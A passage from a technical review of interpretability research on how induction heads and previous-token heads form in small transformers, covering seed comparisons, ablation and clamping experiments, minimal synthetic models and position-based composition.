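The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it is a coincidence that 1.6 is an induction head in two runs. But every run produced at least one previous-token head and one induction head, always in the expected layers. Redwood wrote "reliably" without giving this kind of evidence, though four successes in four runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

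The runs with two previous-token heads are also the runs with two induction heads. The heads might develop in pairs, but with two runs of each kind, this match would occur by chance one time in six.

The stages were less consistent across runs. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four in all five of their seeds, but Wang and colleagues reported that some runs lacked a stage like the one between steps 6,500 and 8,500, when the coefficient for the whole model falls. The stage boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau, which may explain some of the disagreement.

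### Two induction heads with different specialities

At the end of the original run, heads 1.6 and 1.7 had almost the same coefficient on the training text, but 1.6 had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1.6 would matter more for patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the predictions that worsened most for 1.6 did involve more punctuation and special characters.

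Head 1.7 also formed several thousand steps before the other head. In the ARENA model, it was unclear whether a second induction head copies different tokens or just averages out errors. This result suggests a third possibility, that the heads contribute to different kinds of text. The evidence comes from one run and selected examples, and it doesn't show that either head would fail on the other's kind of text.

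### Do the induction heads stand out as a group?

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, tested the grouping with a different measure, which they call susceptibility. It relates one head to one prediction:

`susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)`.

L is the model's overall loss, ℓ is its loss on the prediction in question, and φ is the rise in overall loss when only the head's weights change. Cov is the covariance as the weights vary. If a head helps to predict B after "A B … A", changes to the head that make the model worse overall will tend to make this prediction worse too, so the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues say that a head "expresses" a prediction when the susceptibility is negative and "suppresses" it when the susceptibility is positive.

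They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. In both layers, the first component was nearly the same for all heads and seemed to reflect where words begin and end. It explained 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second.

The second component separated the five heads of the induction circuit (the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads) from the other 11 heads in all four seeds. It explained only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, but this was about 40% and 45% of the variance the first component left unexplained.

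The components are orthogonal, so if the first gives every head about the same weight, the weights in the second must add up to roughly zero. The second component will therefore split the heads into positive and negative groups in any model. The informative findings are which heads fall in each group and that the grouping repeats across seeds.

The claim that the other heads suppress induction shouldn't be taken to mean that they are anti-induction heads. Baker and colleagues counted a repeated pair as an induction pattern only if its second token follows its first at most 5% of the time in general, so heads that predict common continuations will usually favour some other token. If a text contains "Prior Art" and the model later reads "Prior", a head that raises the probability of "to" makes "Art" less likely without responding to the repetition. The researchers' definition of suppression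 allows for this, since it includes predicting an alternative. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and a component's direct effect on the logits.

The current-token head is unexpected, since such a head has no role in the 2021 account. It could be rewriting the current token in the same form that the previous-token heads use to store preceding tokens, which would make the two easier for an induction head to compare. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Wang and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand the head.

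In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used the same measure to map tokens. Each prediction has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and they used UMAP to place predictions with similar values near each other on a flat map. Early in training the map is a thin strip with little order. As the induction circuit forms, the strip thickens and induction patterns separate from other tokens. The maps of all four seeds look much alike.

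UMAP can distort distances and densities, so the shape of the map is weak evidence by itself. But the maps also showed that spaces and line breaks form a separate projection, which the earlier papers had missed. The researchers call it a "spacing fin" and link it to counting space tokens. Training therefore produces at least one specialised structure besides the induction circuit in all these runs.

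### Heads that change role

Wang and colleagues also examined what each head contributed at step 8,500 and again at the end of the original run. They replaced the head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that suffered most in 100,000 samples of text. Several heads had changed:

- Heads 0.1 and 0.4 began by helping with short, common sequences and later became the previous-token heads.
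- Head 0.7 at first completed words such as "transient" and "transformation". By the end it mainly helped to match brackets.
- Head 0.0 at first spread its attention over earlier spaces, but by the end it mostly helped with common phrases.
- Predicting "ago" in phrases such as "years ago" moved from head 0.0 to head 1.0. Head 0.0 kept only the cases where "ago" completes a word, as in "Santiago".

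The change in the previous-token heads may be smaller than it looks. A head that attends to the previous token can already help complete a three-token sequence, because it can read the first token and make the third more likely. It may keep attending to the previous token while induction heads learn to use its output, in which case its label would change because the rest of the model had changed.

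### The eleven other heads

In the original run, the 11 heads outside the circuit are what Wang and colleagues call multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, with or without gaps. Five of these heads are in the first layer and six in the second. Their specialities include:

| Head | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Tokens after a closing parenthesis |
| 1.0 | Numbers, prices and periods of time |
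| 1.3 | The second half of "neither … nor", and full stops in abbreviations |
| 1.4 | "from" after "prevent", "safe" after "keep", and phrases common in news |
| 1.5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks |

These descriptions vary in coverage, with bracket matching, broadly defined, accounting for 98% of the predictions collected for head 1.5 but only 43% of those for head 1.3. The labels also depend on the order of the tests, because an automatic procedure checked for induction first, then brackets, then sequences with gaps, then unbroken sequences. It named each head after its most common pattern, even if that pattern covered a minority of cases. The researchers checked the results by hand. Because they selected the predictions that worsened most, the descriptions reflect where a head is indispensable more than what it does on an average token.

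Heads with higher coefficients had memorised more multigrams. The induction and bracket-matching heads, which a short rule can describe, had lower coefficients. So the coefficient seems to increase roughly with the length of the description a head needs.

### Do they work alone?

The 2021 description of the remaining heads as skip-trigram heads is a fair approximation for many of these. "Keep … safe" has the same form as the 2021 example "keep … in mind", and a single head can handle even an unbroken sequence of three tokens. The description also says that such heads act alone, which fits the first 8,500 training steps better than the finished model.

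Wang and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that the multigram heads later begin to work together. First, they measured each head's coefficient against the predictions of a one-layer transformer, in which no head can use another's output. From about step 6,500, this coefficient fell for the first-layer multigram heads and rose for second-layer heads. They took this to mean that the first-layer heads were giving up simple sequences that a head can predict by itself.

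From step 8,500 to step 17,000, K-composition between the multigram heads of the two layers increased, while composition between multigram heads and induction heads began to fall.

The third piece of evidence is the only direct test. Nested brackets are hard for a head working alone, since it has to distinguish opening brackets that are still open from those already closed. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the first-layer multigram heads with averages, but only in the input to head 1.5. Later in training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets. For brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. Head 1.5 therefore uses the multigram heads for nested brackets but mostly doesn't need them for brackets without nesting.

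Neither the 2021 test for chains of heads nor the 2021 composition diagram rules out similar cooperation in the original model, but the two models may also differ. A model with a 5,000-token vocabulary has to assemble many words that would be single tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary, which makes it more useful for its heads to combine the information they read. The direct test covered only one of the six second-layer multigram heads, and it removed all the first-layer multigram heads together. For the other five, the evidence for cooperation is mainly the composition scores and the changes in the coefficients.

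## Image-and-label models trained from several seeds

Ordinary text gives attention heads many uses besides induction, which complicates comparisons between training runs. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and four colleagues at University College London and Google DeepMind avoided most of this problem by training on a task that a model can solve only by copying from context. Their model in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* has two attention-only layers, eight heads per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream. A training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so they could repeat it from five random initialisations and intervene while the circuit was forming.

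### From text to images and labels

Each sequence has five items, such as

`A 0 B 1 A`,

where A and B are images and 0 and 1 are labels. The model must answer with the label that followed the first A, here 0. The images are handwritten characters from a public dataset called Omniglot, and a separate image-recognition network turns each one into a vector. Most experiments used 50 characters, one drawing of each, and five labels. The researchers assigned the labels afresh for every sequence, so memorising which label belongs to which character was useless.

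The induction circuit carries over directly. At the first label, a previous-token head adds information about image A to the residual stream. An induction head at the final image then attends to the label whose key encodes the same image and copies that label to the output.

This task is easier than language modeling in some ways. The answer is always in the context, so the model can always copy it, and the only two candidates are always in the same two positions. Previous-token heads therefore only need to work at the labels, and the researchers found that they did not reliably attend to the previous token from other positions. Training also scored only the final prediction, whereas a language model has to predict every token.

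The model uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Like the 2021 scheme, it adds nothing to the residual stream.

The trained model also did well on 100 characters it had never seen and on pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training. For the later *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), researchers trained a Llama 3 model to match and copy random vectors, then froze everything except its input and output projections. The model still learned the Omniglot task with two pairs and five labels, which supports the view that the task needs only a general matching mechanism. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes the same two steps in another item-and-label model, where the first layer combines each item with its label and the second matches and copies.

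### Eight heads where one would do

Early in training, the model learned to split its probability equally between the two labels in the context. This gives an accuracy of 50% and a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. After a long plateau, the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. The induction heads formed during this drop.

The researchers compared the heads by measuring how much more attention each one paid to the correct label than to the wrong one. This gap ranges from −1 to 1. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction-like behaviour. Head 1.3 (in the numbering used for the other models) formed first and ended with the largest gap.

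Removing any one of the other seven heads made almost no difference, and even removing head 1.3 lowered the score by only a percentage point or two. The researchers then switched off every second-layer head except one. Head 1.3 alone reached 98%, about the same as the other seven together.

Removing one head at a time can make every head look useless even when the heads together produce the correct answers. Suppose each of the eight heads raises the correct label's logit by 1 relative to the wrong label's, and ignore the three labels that are not in the context. With all eight heads, the correct label leads by 8 and the loss is 0.0003. With any one head removed, the lead is 7, the loss is 0.0009, and every answer is still correct.

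When the researchers switched on the real heads one by one, from the largest attention gap to the smallest, the loss also fell each time, though by unequal amounts. It still fell at each step when they left out head 1.3.

They also trained the network eight more times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one. All eight networks learned the task almost perfectly, but the drop in loss came somewhat later. So one induction head is enough to learn the task, and the others seem to make learning faster. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a similar task in a model with a single head per layer.

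Some of the redundancy may come from scoring only the last prediction. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) trained two-layer models with one to eight heads per layer on another induction task. When only the last prediction was scored, all the heads duplicated each other. The researchers discarded runs with accuracy of 95% or less, so these experiments can't show how often training fails.

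Language models have several induction heads too. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads with induction scores above 0.3, compared with four in models with a built-in copying component. Heads in language models may also compensate for each other. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), some induction heads in Pythia 160M, a small public model, became much weaker while others became stronger.

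### Which first-layer heads supply them

The researchers identified three previous-token heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, from their attention patterns. To learn what the first layer contributes, they used both the pattern-preserving ablation and a value-preserving one, which keeps the second layer's values but lets its attention change.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention preserved | Accuracy with values preserved |
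|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The three previous-token heads matter almost entirely through attention, as the 2021 account predicts, but the other five matter through the values, which it does not predict. The induction heads in this model copy the label's own embedding together with what other first-layer heads have added to it. This V-composition contradicts the claim that heads compose almost only through keys, at least for this task.

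The researchers suspect that these five heads make copying easier to learn. When they forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token throughout training, learning was much slower. Forcing only some of the heads made little difference.

Removing all eight heads does less damage than removing five when attention is preserved. This is probably because the previous-token heads also write into the values, where their output hurts performance. In a related test, removing the previous-token heads while preserving attention improved performance.

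The value-preserving results also suggest that heads other than these three help with matching. Accuracy without the three is still about 70%, well above the 50% expected from choosing between the two labels at random. It falls to 11% only when the other five heads are also removed.

To trace the connections, the researchers left one head active in each layer, kept the second layer's values, and looked for pairs that scored above 50%:

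| Previous-token head | Induction heads it can supply |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1, 1.3 |

The connections between previous-token heads and induction heads are many-to-many. Head 0.2 supplies three induction heads, and head 1.3 can take input from any of the three previous-token heads. The strongest pair, 0.2 and 1.3, reached 90% by itself. Removing the previous-token heads one at a time would have suggested that 0.2 was the only supplier, because only its removal had a strong effect.

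The researchers also computed composition scores for these connections. The scores identified the strongest links, including the one from 0.2 to 1.3, but were much noisier than the ablations. That noise is another reason to be careful with composition diagrams that seem to show one dominant supplier.

### Perfect attention, imperfect copying

When a head gives the wrong answer, it may have attended to the wrong label or failed to copy the right one. The researchers separated these two causes by leaving one second-layer head active and setting its attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else. Any remaining errors come from copying, which here includes whatever the first layer has added to the values. The table lists the heads from largest attention gap to smallest.

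| Only active head | Accuracy with learned attention | Accuracy with perfect attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 76.5% | 82.8% |
| 1.2 | 75.1% | 82.7% |
| 1.7 | 58.9% | 70.7% |
| 1.5 | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| 1.0 | 40.3% | 50.0% |
| 1.4 | 42.9% | 62.1% |
| 1.6 | 29.2% | 28.5% |

Head 1.3 copies almost perfectly. With perfect attention, it made 58 errors on 78,400 training sequences, down from 1,553, so nearly all of its errors had come from attention. Heads 1.1 and 1.2 still got about one sequence in six wrong. Perfect attention hardly helped head 1.5, and head 1.6's accuracy was little better than the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels.

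An induction score would miss these failures. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found the same problem when looking for the training examples that promote induction heads. A score based only on matching worked less well than one that covered the whole head.

However, this test is harsh, because training only required the heads to produce the right answer together, and a head may depend on the others for some labels. Head 1.6 could solve the task when it was the only second-layer head during training, so its poor result here reflects what it learned alongside seven other heads rather than a limit on what it can learn.

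The copying errors also depend on the label. Head 1.3 made relatively more of them on labels 1 and 3, while heads 1.1 and 1.5, which formed later, made almost none on those labels. This raises the possibility that later heads form to correct what earlier ones get wrong, which could also explain why two heads in the ARENA model might share the copying. The researchers call this the "residual heads" hypothesis and tested it in three ways:

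- **Errors with learned attention.** If the later heads specialise in 1.3's mistakes, they should do unusually well on the 1,553 sequences that 1.3 gets wrong. All seven did worse on these than on the full training set, which suggests that the sequences are simply harder.
- **Errors with perfect attention.** On the 58 sequences that 1.3 still gets wrong, head 1.1 was right 86.2% of the time, against 82.8% overall. But that is 50 correct answers where its usual accuracy would give 48. Head 1.2 managed only 12, so it seems to share many of 1.3's weaknesses.
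- **Training in pairs.** Networks with 1.3 and one other head learned almost as fast as the full network. But the order in which the different pairs learned did not match the order in which the heads formed in the full network.

The researchers found the evidence mixed. The differences between labels are real in this model, but there is little sign that later heads form to fix earlier errors.

### Holding part of the circuit fixed

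The sudden drop in loss could mean that some part of the circuit is hard to learn, or that several easy parts are useless until the others exist. To find out which, the researchers used a method they call clamping. They set part of the model's computation to its ideal result from the start of training and let the rest learn normally. They kept only head 1.3 active in the second layer, and the loss still dropped suddenly.

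| What they clamped | What the model had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The previous-token step, including what it writes | Matching and copying | A much sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
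| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

("Iterations" here probably means training sequences, since a standard run of a million sequences has only about 31,000 updates.)

The researchers concluded that three sub-circuits interact. One attends to the previous token and passes it on, another matches the query to the key, and a third copies the label. Each improves steadily when the other two already work. Earlier explanations focused on the first two sub-circuits, so the main surprise was that copying also contributes to the delay.

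A small mathematical model shows how this produces a plateau. Let three numbers a, b and c stand for the quality of the three sub-circuits, and suppose that the loss is

`½ (1 − abc)²`.

(The researchers used vectors, but single numbers show the same effect.) Gradient descent changes a at the rate

`(1 − abc) × bc`.

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. It rises to about 0.1 if we clamp c to 1, and to 0.9 if we clamp both b and c to 1. When none are clamped, the small values slow each other's growth at first, and then all three accelerate together. If two are clamped, the remaining error shrinks at a constant percentage rate and the loss falls smoothly.

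The same explanation accounts for some effects of the training data. Using more characters slowed only the learning of matching, while using more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

Checking saved copies of a normally trained model would have separated the parts less clearly. When the researchers gave each saved copy perfect attention, copying also seemed to improve suddenly, because during normal training it could not develop until the other parts had.

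Clamping changes the problem slightly, though. When the previous-token step is clamped, the second layer receives the image and the label as separate inputs, so the model doesn't have to separate them from a single vector. The copying clamp rules out the three labels that are not in the context. Both changes make the remaining parts easier to learn than in a normal run.

### What repeats across seeds

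A seed can change a model's starting weights or the order of its training data. The researchers varied these separately and found little or no difference when they changed only the data order. Changing the starting weights had more effect, and they compared five such initialisations:

| Finding | Across five initialisations |
|---|---|
| Heads with larger attention gaps do better alone, in both accuracy and loss | Strong correlation |
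| The strongest heads can mostly solve the task alone | Holds |
| Three sub-circuits interact to produce the drop | Holds |
| More labels delay the drop | Holds for most, but 15 labels were sometimes as quick as 10 |
| Heads that learn faster alone end up stronger | Weaker correlation |

The first and last results compare all 40 second-layer heads from the five runs. The eight heads in a run are trained together, and a strong one leaves less for the others to do, so the 40 heads are not independent observations.

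The weaker link matters for the idea that heads compete to reduce the loss and the fastest becomes the strongest. In the main run, head 1.3 learned fastest when trained alone and also became the strongest head in the full network. But head 1.1, the second strongest, was the third slowest when trained alone. How strong a head becomes therefore seems to depend partly on which other heads are forming.

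*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* includes a simpler model, a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, in which any two heads can form the circuit. The starting weights determine which pair wins, but the winner isn't always the pair whose own connection starts out strongest. For the pair in layers 1 and 2 to win, its own connection and the one between layers 2 and 3 must both start out strong. According to the researchers, this is because the pair in layers 2 and 3 holds back the pair in layers 1 and 3, which would otherwise win.

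Runs can also differ even when their heads play the same roles. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* trained networks from three initialisations and found several previous-token heads in each. The researchers then gave a new network the trained first layer from one of these three and trained only the rest. The new network learned much faster with the first layer trained from its own initialisation than with either of the others. All three first layers do the same job, but they write the information into different directions of the residual stream, and a second layer has to learn to read from those directions. This is why the researchers clamped activations instead of weights.

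The results on many-to-many wiring and on how copying errors depend on the label come from one run. The seed comparison does not cover them, and the particular connections and labels may well differ in another run.

### When the first layer changes its role

The model can solve the 2024 task only by copying from context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) used a task that the model could also solve by memorising labels. There were 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each, and every character kept the same label throughout training. One of the two images in the context always showed the same character as the final image, so the model could still copy the label. The model had the same number of layers and heads as before, but used learned position embeddings.

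The researchers swapped the two labels in the context to see which strategy the model mainly used. A model that relies on induction gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. Induction appeared first and dominated for a while. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then memory took over.

The second strategy relies partly on memory but still needs the correct label to be in the context. The second-layer heads attend to the label that the final image had during training, even if that label now follows the wrong image, and copy it. At the end of training, accuracy on a test of this strategy was 98.7%, with 50% expected by chance. Removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys reduced accuracy to 57.5%, compared with 59.3% for values and 95.4% for queries. Substantial V-composition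 therefore also appeared with a different position encoding, although the model was using a different strategy.

The second layer hardly changed during the switch. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the model with the one from the end of training, those versions behaved almost as before, as long as the induction heads had already formed. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Before the switch, they supplied information about the preceding image at each label. Afterward, they probably supplied something like the typical image for that label, though the researchers could not verify this directly.

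So the same second-layer heads can serve as induction heads at one point in training and do something else later. Singh's doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (2025), describes the two strategies as sharing two of the three sub-circuits.

This sharing also helps induction form. When the researchers randomised the labels of the 12,800 characters, so that only induction could work, a new model got stuck on a long plateau. A model given the second layer from the earlier run learned quickly, even though that run had ended with the other strategy.

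Induction did not fade when the matching image in the context was the same drawing as the final image, which makes matching easier. The main 2024 experiments also met this condition because they used only one drawing of each character.

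## Minimal models trained on synthetic sequences

The image-and-label models had eight heads in each layer, most of which were dispensable. Other researchers have trained models with fewer parts, or with one part changed, to find out what the circuit requires. Some of these models contain MLPs, the layers of neurons that attention-only models lack.

| Model | Heads per layer | MLPs | Training data | Seeds | How the researchers identified head roles |
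|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-head model (2025) | 1 | No | Random pairs of items and labels | Not stated | Weights |
| Gaussian models (2026) | 9 | Yes | Random vectors | Not stated | Attention patterns |
| Repeated-letter model (2022 or later) | 4 | No | Six-letter blocks, each written four times | Not stated | Attention patterns and eigenvalues |
| Masked diffusion models (2026) | 16 | No | Web text | Three per depth | Attention patterns, ablation and weights |

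The diffusion models are the only ones here that learned from real text. Their researchers used random tokens just for testing.

### One head in each layer

For *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, researchers at ETH Zürich trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head per layer, for 300 steps. Each sequence had eight item-label pairs followed by a query item, and the model had to output that item's label. The 16 tokens in the pairs were all different and came from a vocabulary of 32. Each sequence started at a random place within a block of 32 positions, so the pairs had no fixed positions.

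This design removes two complications found in other models. Each layer has only one head, so several heads cannot share a role. Each head is also as wide as the residual stream, at 2,048 dimensions, so it can copy a token without compressing it.

The researchers rewrote the weights in terms of the only directions the model ever uses. These are the token and position embeddings, the first head's copies of them, the second head's copies of them, and the second head's copies of the first head's copies. Each group has 64 directions, one for each token and position, so all four fit easily into 2,048 dimensions. In these terms, each of the three main matrices is dominated by one line:

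- In the first layer's QK circuit, every position attends to the one before it.
- In the second layer's QK circuit, the current token matches an identical token that the first head has copied.
- In the output matrix, each token copied by the second head raises its own logit.

This is the 2021 circuit, including K-composition, in weights that describe the model's behaviour on any input. The researchers attribute the remaining noise to randomness in the starting weights and training batches. They show the matrices as plots but do not report a diagonal accuracy.

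### Three directions out of nineteen

To analyse training mathematically, the researchers simplified the model again. The model now appends each layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, so different pieces of information can't overlap. Items and labels are random vectors of D numbers. A random tag replaces the position embedding, and the label in each pair carries its item's tag with the tag's two halves swapped.

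This model has 28D² weights, or 7,168 when D is 16. The researchers proved that training moves them along only 19 directions, whatever the value of D. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items and labels in the same way leaves the task unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged. Very few matrices have this property. Take a block of weights

`[[a,b],[c,d]]`.

Reversing the sign of the first coordinate turns b and c into −b and −c, so both must be zero. Swapping the two coordinates exchanges a and d, so they must be equal, which leaves only a multiple of the identity matrix. Blocks that compare tags can also contain a multiple of the matrix that swaps the halves. The first layer has three such multiples, the second has 12 and the output has four. Weights that start at zero already have this form, and the gradient preserves it.

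The proof assumes that training starts from zero and averages over all possible data at every step. Weights from ordinary training on batches had the predicted structure too.

Only three of the 19 parameters grew large. The first, α, makes each label attend to its item. The second, β, makes the query attend to a label that has copied a matching item, and the third, γ, makes the model output that label. Training only these three made the loss fall in almost the same way, but slightly sooner. They correspond to the previous-token, matching and copying sub-circuits in the clamping experiments on image-and-label models.

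The first two depend strongly on each other. With N pairs and a query about the last one, the second head's attention to the correct label is

`s / (s + 2N − 1)`, where `s = exp(β e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2))`.

For eight pairs, this gives:

| α | β | Attention to the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 0 | 5 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 87% |

### Formation time and context length

The researchers also proved that γ always develops first, β second and α last. For long contexts, the time until all three have formed grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs.

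An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so with N pairs in the context, the second head at first outputs an average of 2N vectors, one of which is the correct label. Copying this average is slightly better than outputting nothing, so γ starts to grow at a rate proportional to 1/N.

Matching improves more slowly. The first head also computes averages, and the average at each label includes that label's own item with a weight of roughly 1/N, which gives the query a weak match. The second head's attention is still spread over the whole context, which contributes another factor of 1/N, so β grows at a rate proportional to 1/N². Once matching and copying both work, training strongly favors attention from each label to its own item, and α grows next.

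In the small language model that Timaeus followed through training, the previous-token heads' attention patterns changed before those of the induction heads. One possible reason for the different order is that a previous-token head in a language model is useful by itself, since it helps complete common three-token sequences, whereas in the item-label task it is useful only as part of the circuit.

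The formation-time proof assumes that only the three numbers can change, all the input vectors are orthogonal, the query always concerns the last pair, and no position can attend to itself. The experiments that confirmed it counted α and β as formed at 0.1, whereas the proof uses 0.5. They also trained only the same three numbers, so the square law is untested in a standard transformer.

It also may not carry over directly to text, where words often recur soon after their first use. The researchers suggest that this clustering shortens the effective context, which could help explain why clustering encourages models to learn from context.

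### Vectors in place of tokens

For *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, researchers at EPFL replaced tokens with random vectors. In the standard experiments, the model reads eight or 16 vectors and then a query that resembles one of them. It must output a fixed transformation of the vector that followed the match. Every sequence uses new vectors, so the model has no vocabulary to memorise. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the query and the matching vector had a correlation of 0.69.

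The models are small versions of Llama 3 and GPT-2, with MLPs and nine 32-dimensional heads per layer. Most have two layers. The researchers gave each head three scores: its attention to the previous position, its attention from the query to the vector after the match, and its induction score on a repeated block of random vectors.

At step 120 of the closely studied run, every head scored near zero on all three measures. By step 200, the loss had dropped, first-layer heads attended to the previous position, and second-layer heads had become induction heads. The attention patterns remained clear when the researchers averaged all nine heads in a layer, so most heads in each layer probably had the same role. The exact step numbers mean little because the learning rate was still rising from zero during this period.

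The induction test was harder than the training task. In this run the model trained on sequences of nine vectors, and only its answer at the last position counted. The test used 16 vectors and measured attention at each of the last eight. The high scores show that the heads also worked at positions that never appeared in training.

The researchers varied the context length, vector size, learning rate and depth, with up to 32 layers. Every model that solved the task had both kinds of heads, which formed as the loss fell. With longer contexts, the heads formed later and more gradually. This agrees with the direction of the ETH Zürich result, though not specifically with its square law. One-layer models never solved the task. Neither did several kinds of models without attention, even with 30 times as many training steps.

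These results are good evidence that the division of roles between layers is robust to the type of data. They are weaker evidence about the connection between the heads, because the researchers did not ablate the heads or trace composition through the weights. The models also contain MLPs, so some of the computation could happen outside the attention heads.

The researchers also studied what happens when matching is the only part left to learn. They fixed the first layer as a perfect previous-token head, gave the second layer a perfect copying circuit, and trained only the matrix W that compares the query q with earlier vectors. The margin for a wrong candidate is

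`(x_match − x_other)^T W q`,

which is how far the correct score exceeds the wrong one. Softmax never gives the correct candidate exactly all of the attention, however large the margin, so the loss can always fall a little further if W grows. The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, W grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Its direction approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a matrix of that size. Some runs came close to this direction. Others reached a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to 0.95 with it, and it is unclear whether more training would have closed the gap.

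### A failure on repeated letters

Good performance on a synthetic task does not guarantee a general circuit. In another experiment, a two-layer attention-only model with four heads per layer learned 24-letter sequences made by repeating a block such as ABCDEF. Its average loss was 1.40 on random test sequences and 2.31 on sequences whose blocks contained doubled letters, such as AABBCC.

The weights suggest why. The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding has a copying score close to −1, so each letter lowers its own logit. The first-layer heads also lower the logits of the letters they attend to. Most blocks have only six letters, so ruling out a few recent ones narrows the choice considerably. But in AABBCC, the model often rules out the correct letter.

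Even a perfect one-token induction circuit would show part of this increase. In AABBCC, each letter is followed once by itself and once by a different letter, so matching on that letter alone leaves two equally likely predictions. The resulting loss is log 2, or 0.69, for each letter in the repeated blocks. Averaged over the whole sequence, this is roughly 0.5, a little over half the observed increase. The model would have to match on two letters or use position to avoid this loss.

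The model was also far from perfect on ordinary sequences. The random letters of the first block are unpredictable and contribute about 0.7 to the average loss, but the remaining letters should add almost nothing to it. A one-layer model with blended keys, as in the test by Olsson and colleagues, had a slightly lower loss on ordinary sequences (1.24) and did equally badly on doubled letters.

A second test used two different blocks, as in XYZRSTABCDEF. The experimenter predicted from the weights that the two-layer model would continue with the older block, because it suppresses the most recent letters. Its loss was 0.73 per letter when the text continued with XYZRST twice, and 6.42 when it continued with ABCDEF twice. Uniform guessing among 26 letters would give 3.26. The induction head in attn-only-2l instead favours recent matches. Second-layer heads in the letter model appear to use K-composition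 with a first-layer head, but the experimenter was less confident about this part of the explanation.

### Moving positions instead of tokens

Pointer arithmetic, in which a model copies positions instead of tokens, uses Q-composition. Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compare it step by step with the usual K-composition. For A B C A, the two methods work as follows:

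| | K-composition | Q-composition with positions |
|---|---|---|
| Where the first-layer head writes | Position 2, at B | Position 4, at the second A |
| What it attends to | The previous position | An earlier copy of the same token |
| What it copies | The token A | The position, 1 |
| What the induction head looks for | A key that contains A | Position 2, one after the copied position |

In both cases, the induction head attends to B and copies it.

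In the Transformer Circuits Thread exercise that builds this method by hand, a head that attends to tokens like the current one also attends to the current token itself, so it copies a blend of both positions. The induction head can correct for this because the current position is already in the residual stream.

The position encoding determines whether a model can use this method at all:

| Position encoding | Can a first-layer head copy a position? | Two-layer models with this encoding |
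|---|---|---|
| Vectors added to the residual stream | Yes | attn-only-2l, the one-head model, the GPT-2 versions of the Gaussian model |
| Vectors added only to queries and keys | No | The 2021 model, the ARENA model, the Timaeus models, the repeated-letter model |
| Rotary encoding | No | The 2024 image-and-label models, the Llama 3 versions of the Gaussian model |

A model in the last two rows might work out positions from its attention patterns. But it would normally need one layer to do this, another to copy the position and a third to use it, so two layers would not be enough.

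Li and colleagues write that earlier work discovered both kinds of induction in two-layer attention-only models. However, they describe the position method only with a diagram and a list of matching conditions, and do not analyze trained two-layer weights. They are mainly interested in a model of human memory that works in a similar way. The 2021 model could not have used the position method, and nobody appears to have published an ablation or weight analysis that shows a trained two-layer model using it.

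The evidence suggests that the models that could have used the position method don't use it. In attn-only-2l, the evidence favours a previous-token head and a second backward-looking head that supply tokens. The GPT-2 versions of the Gaussian model develop a strong previous-token head, which the position method doesn't need. The evidence is clearest in the one-head model, whose weights show K-composition even though its position embeddings are in the residual stream.

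A possible explanation comes from the simplified model with 19 directions, three of which would together form the position circuit, with tags in place of positions. Two of those three stayed small. Before training, the average at each label already contains that label's item, which gives K-composition a faint signal to build on. The average at the query contains every pair's tag equally, so it does not indicate which pair is correct. The first-layer and second-layer parts of the position circuit are therefore useful only once both have developed. The researchers do not make this comparison, but it follows from their equations.

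### Matching the neighbours of a hidden token

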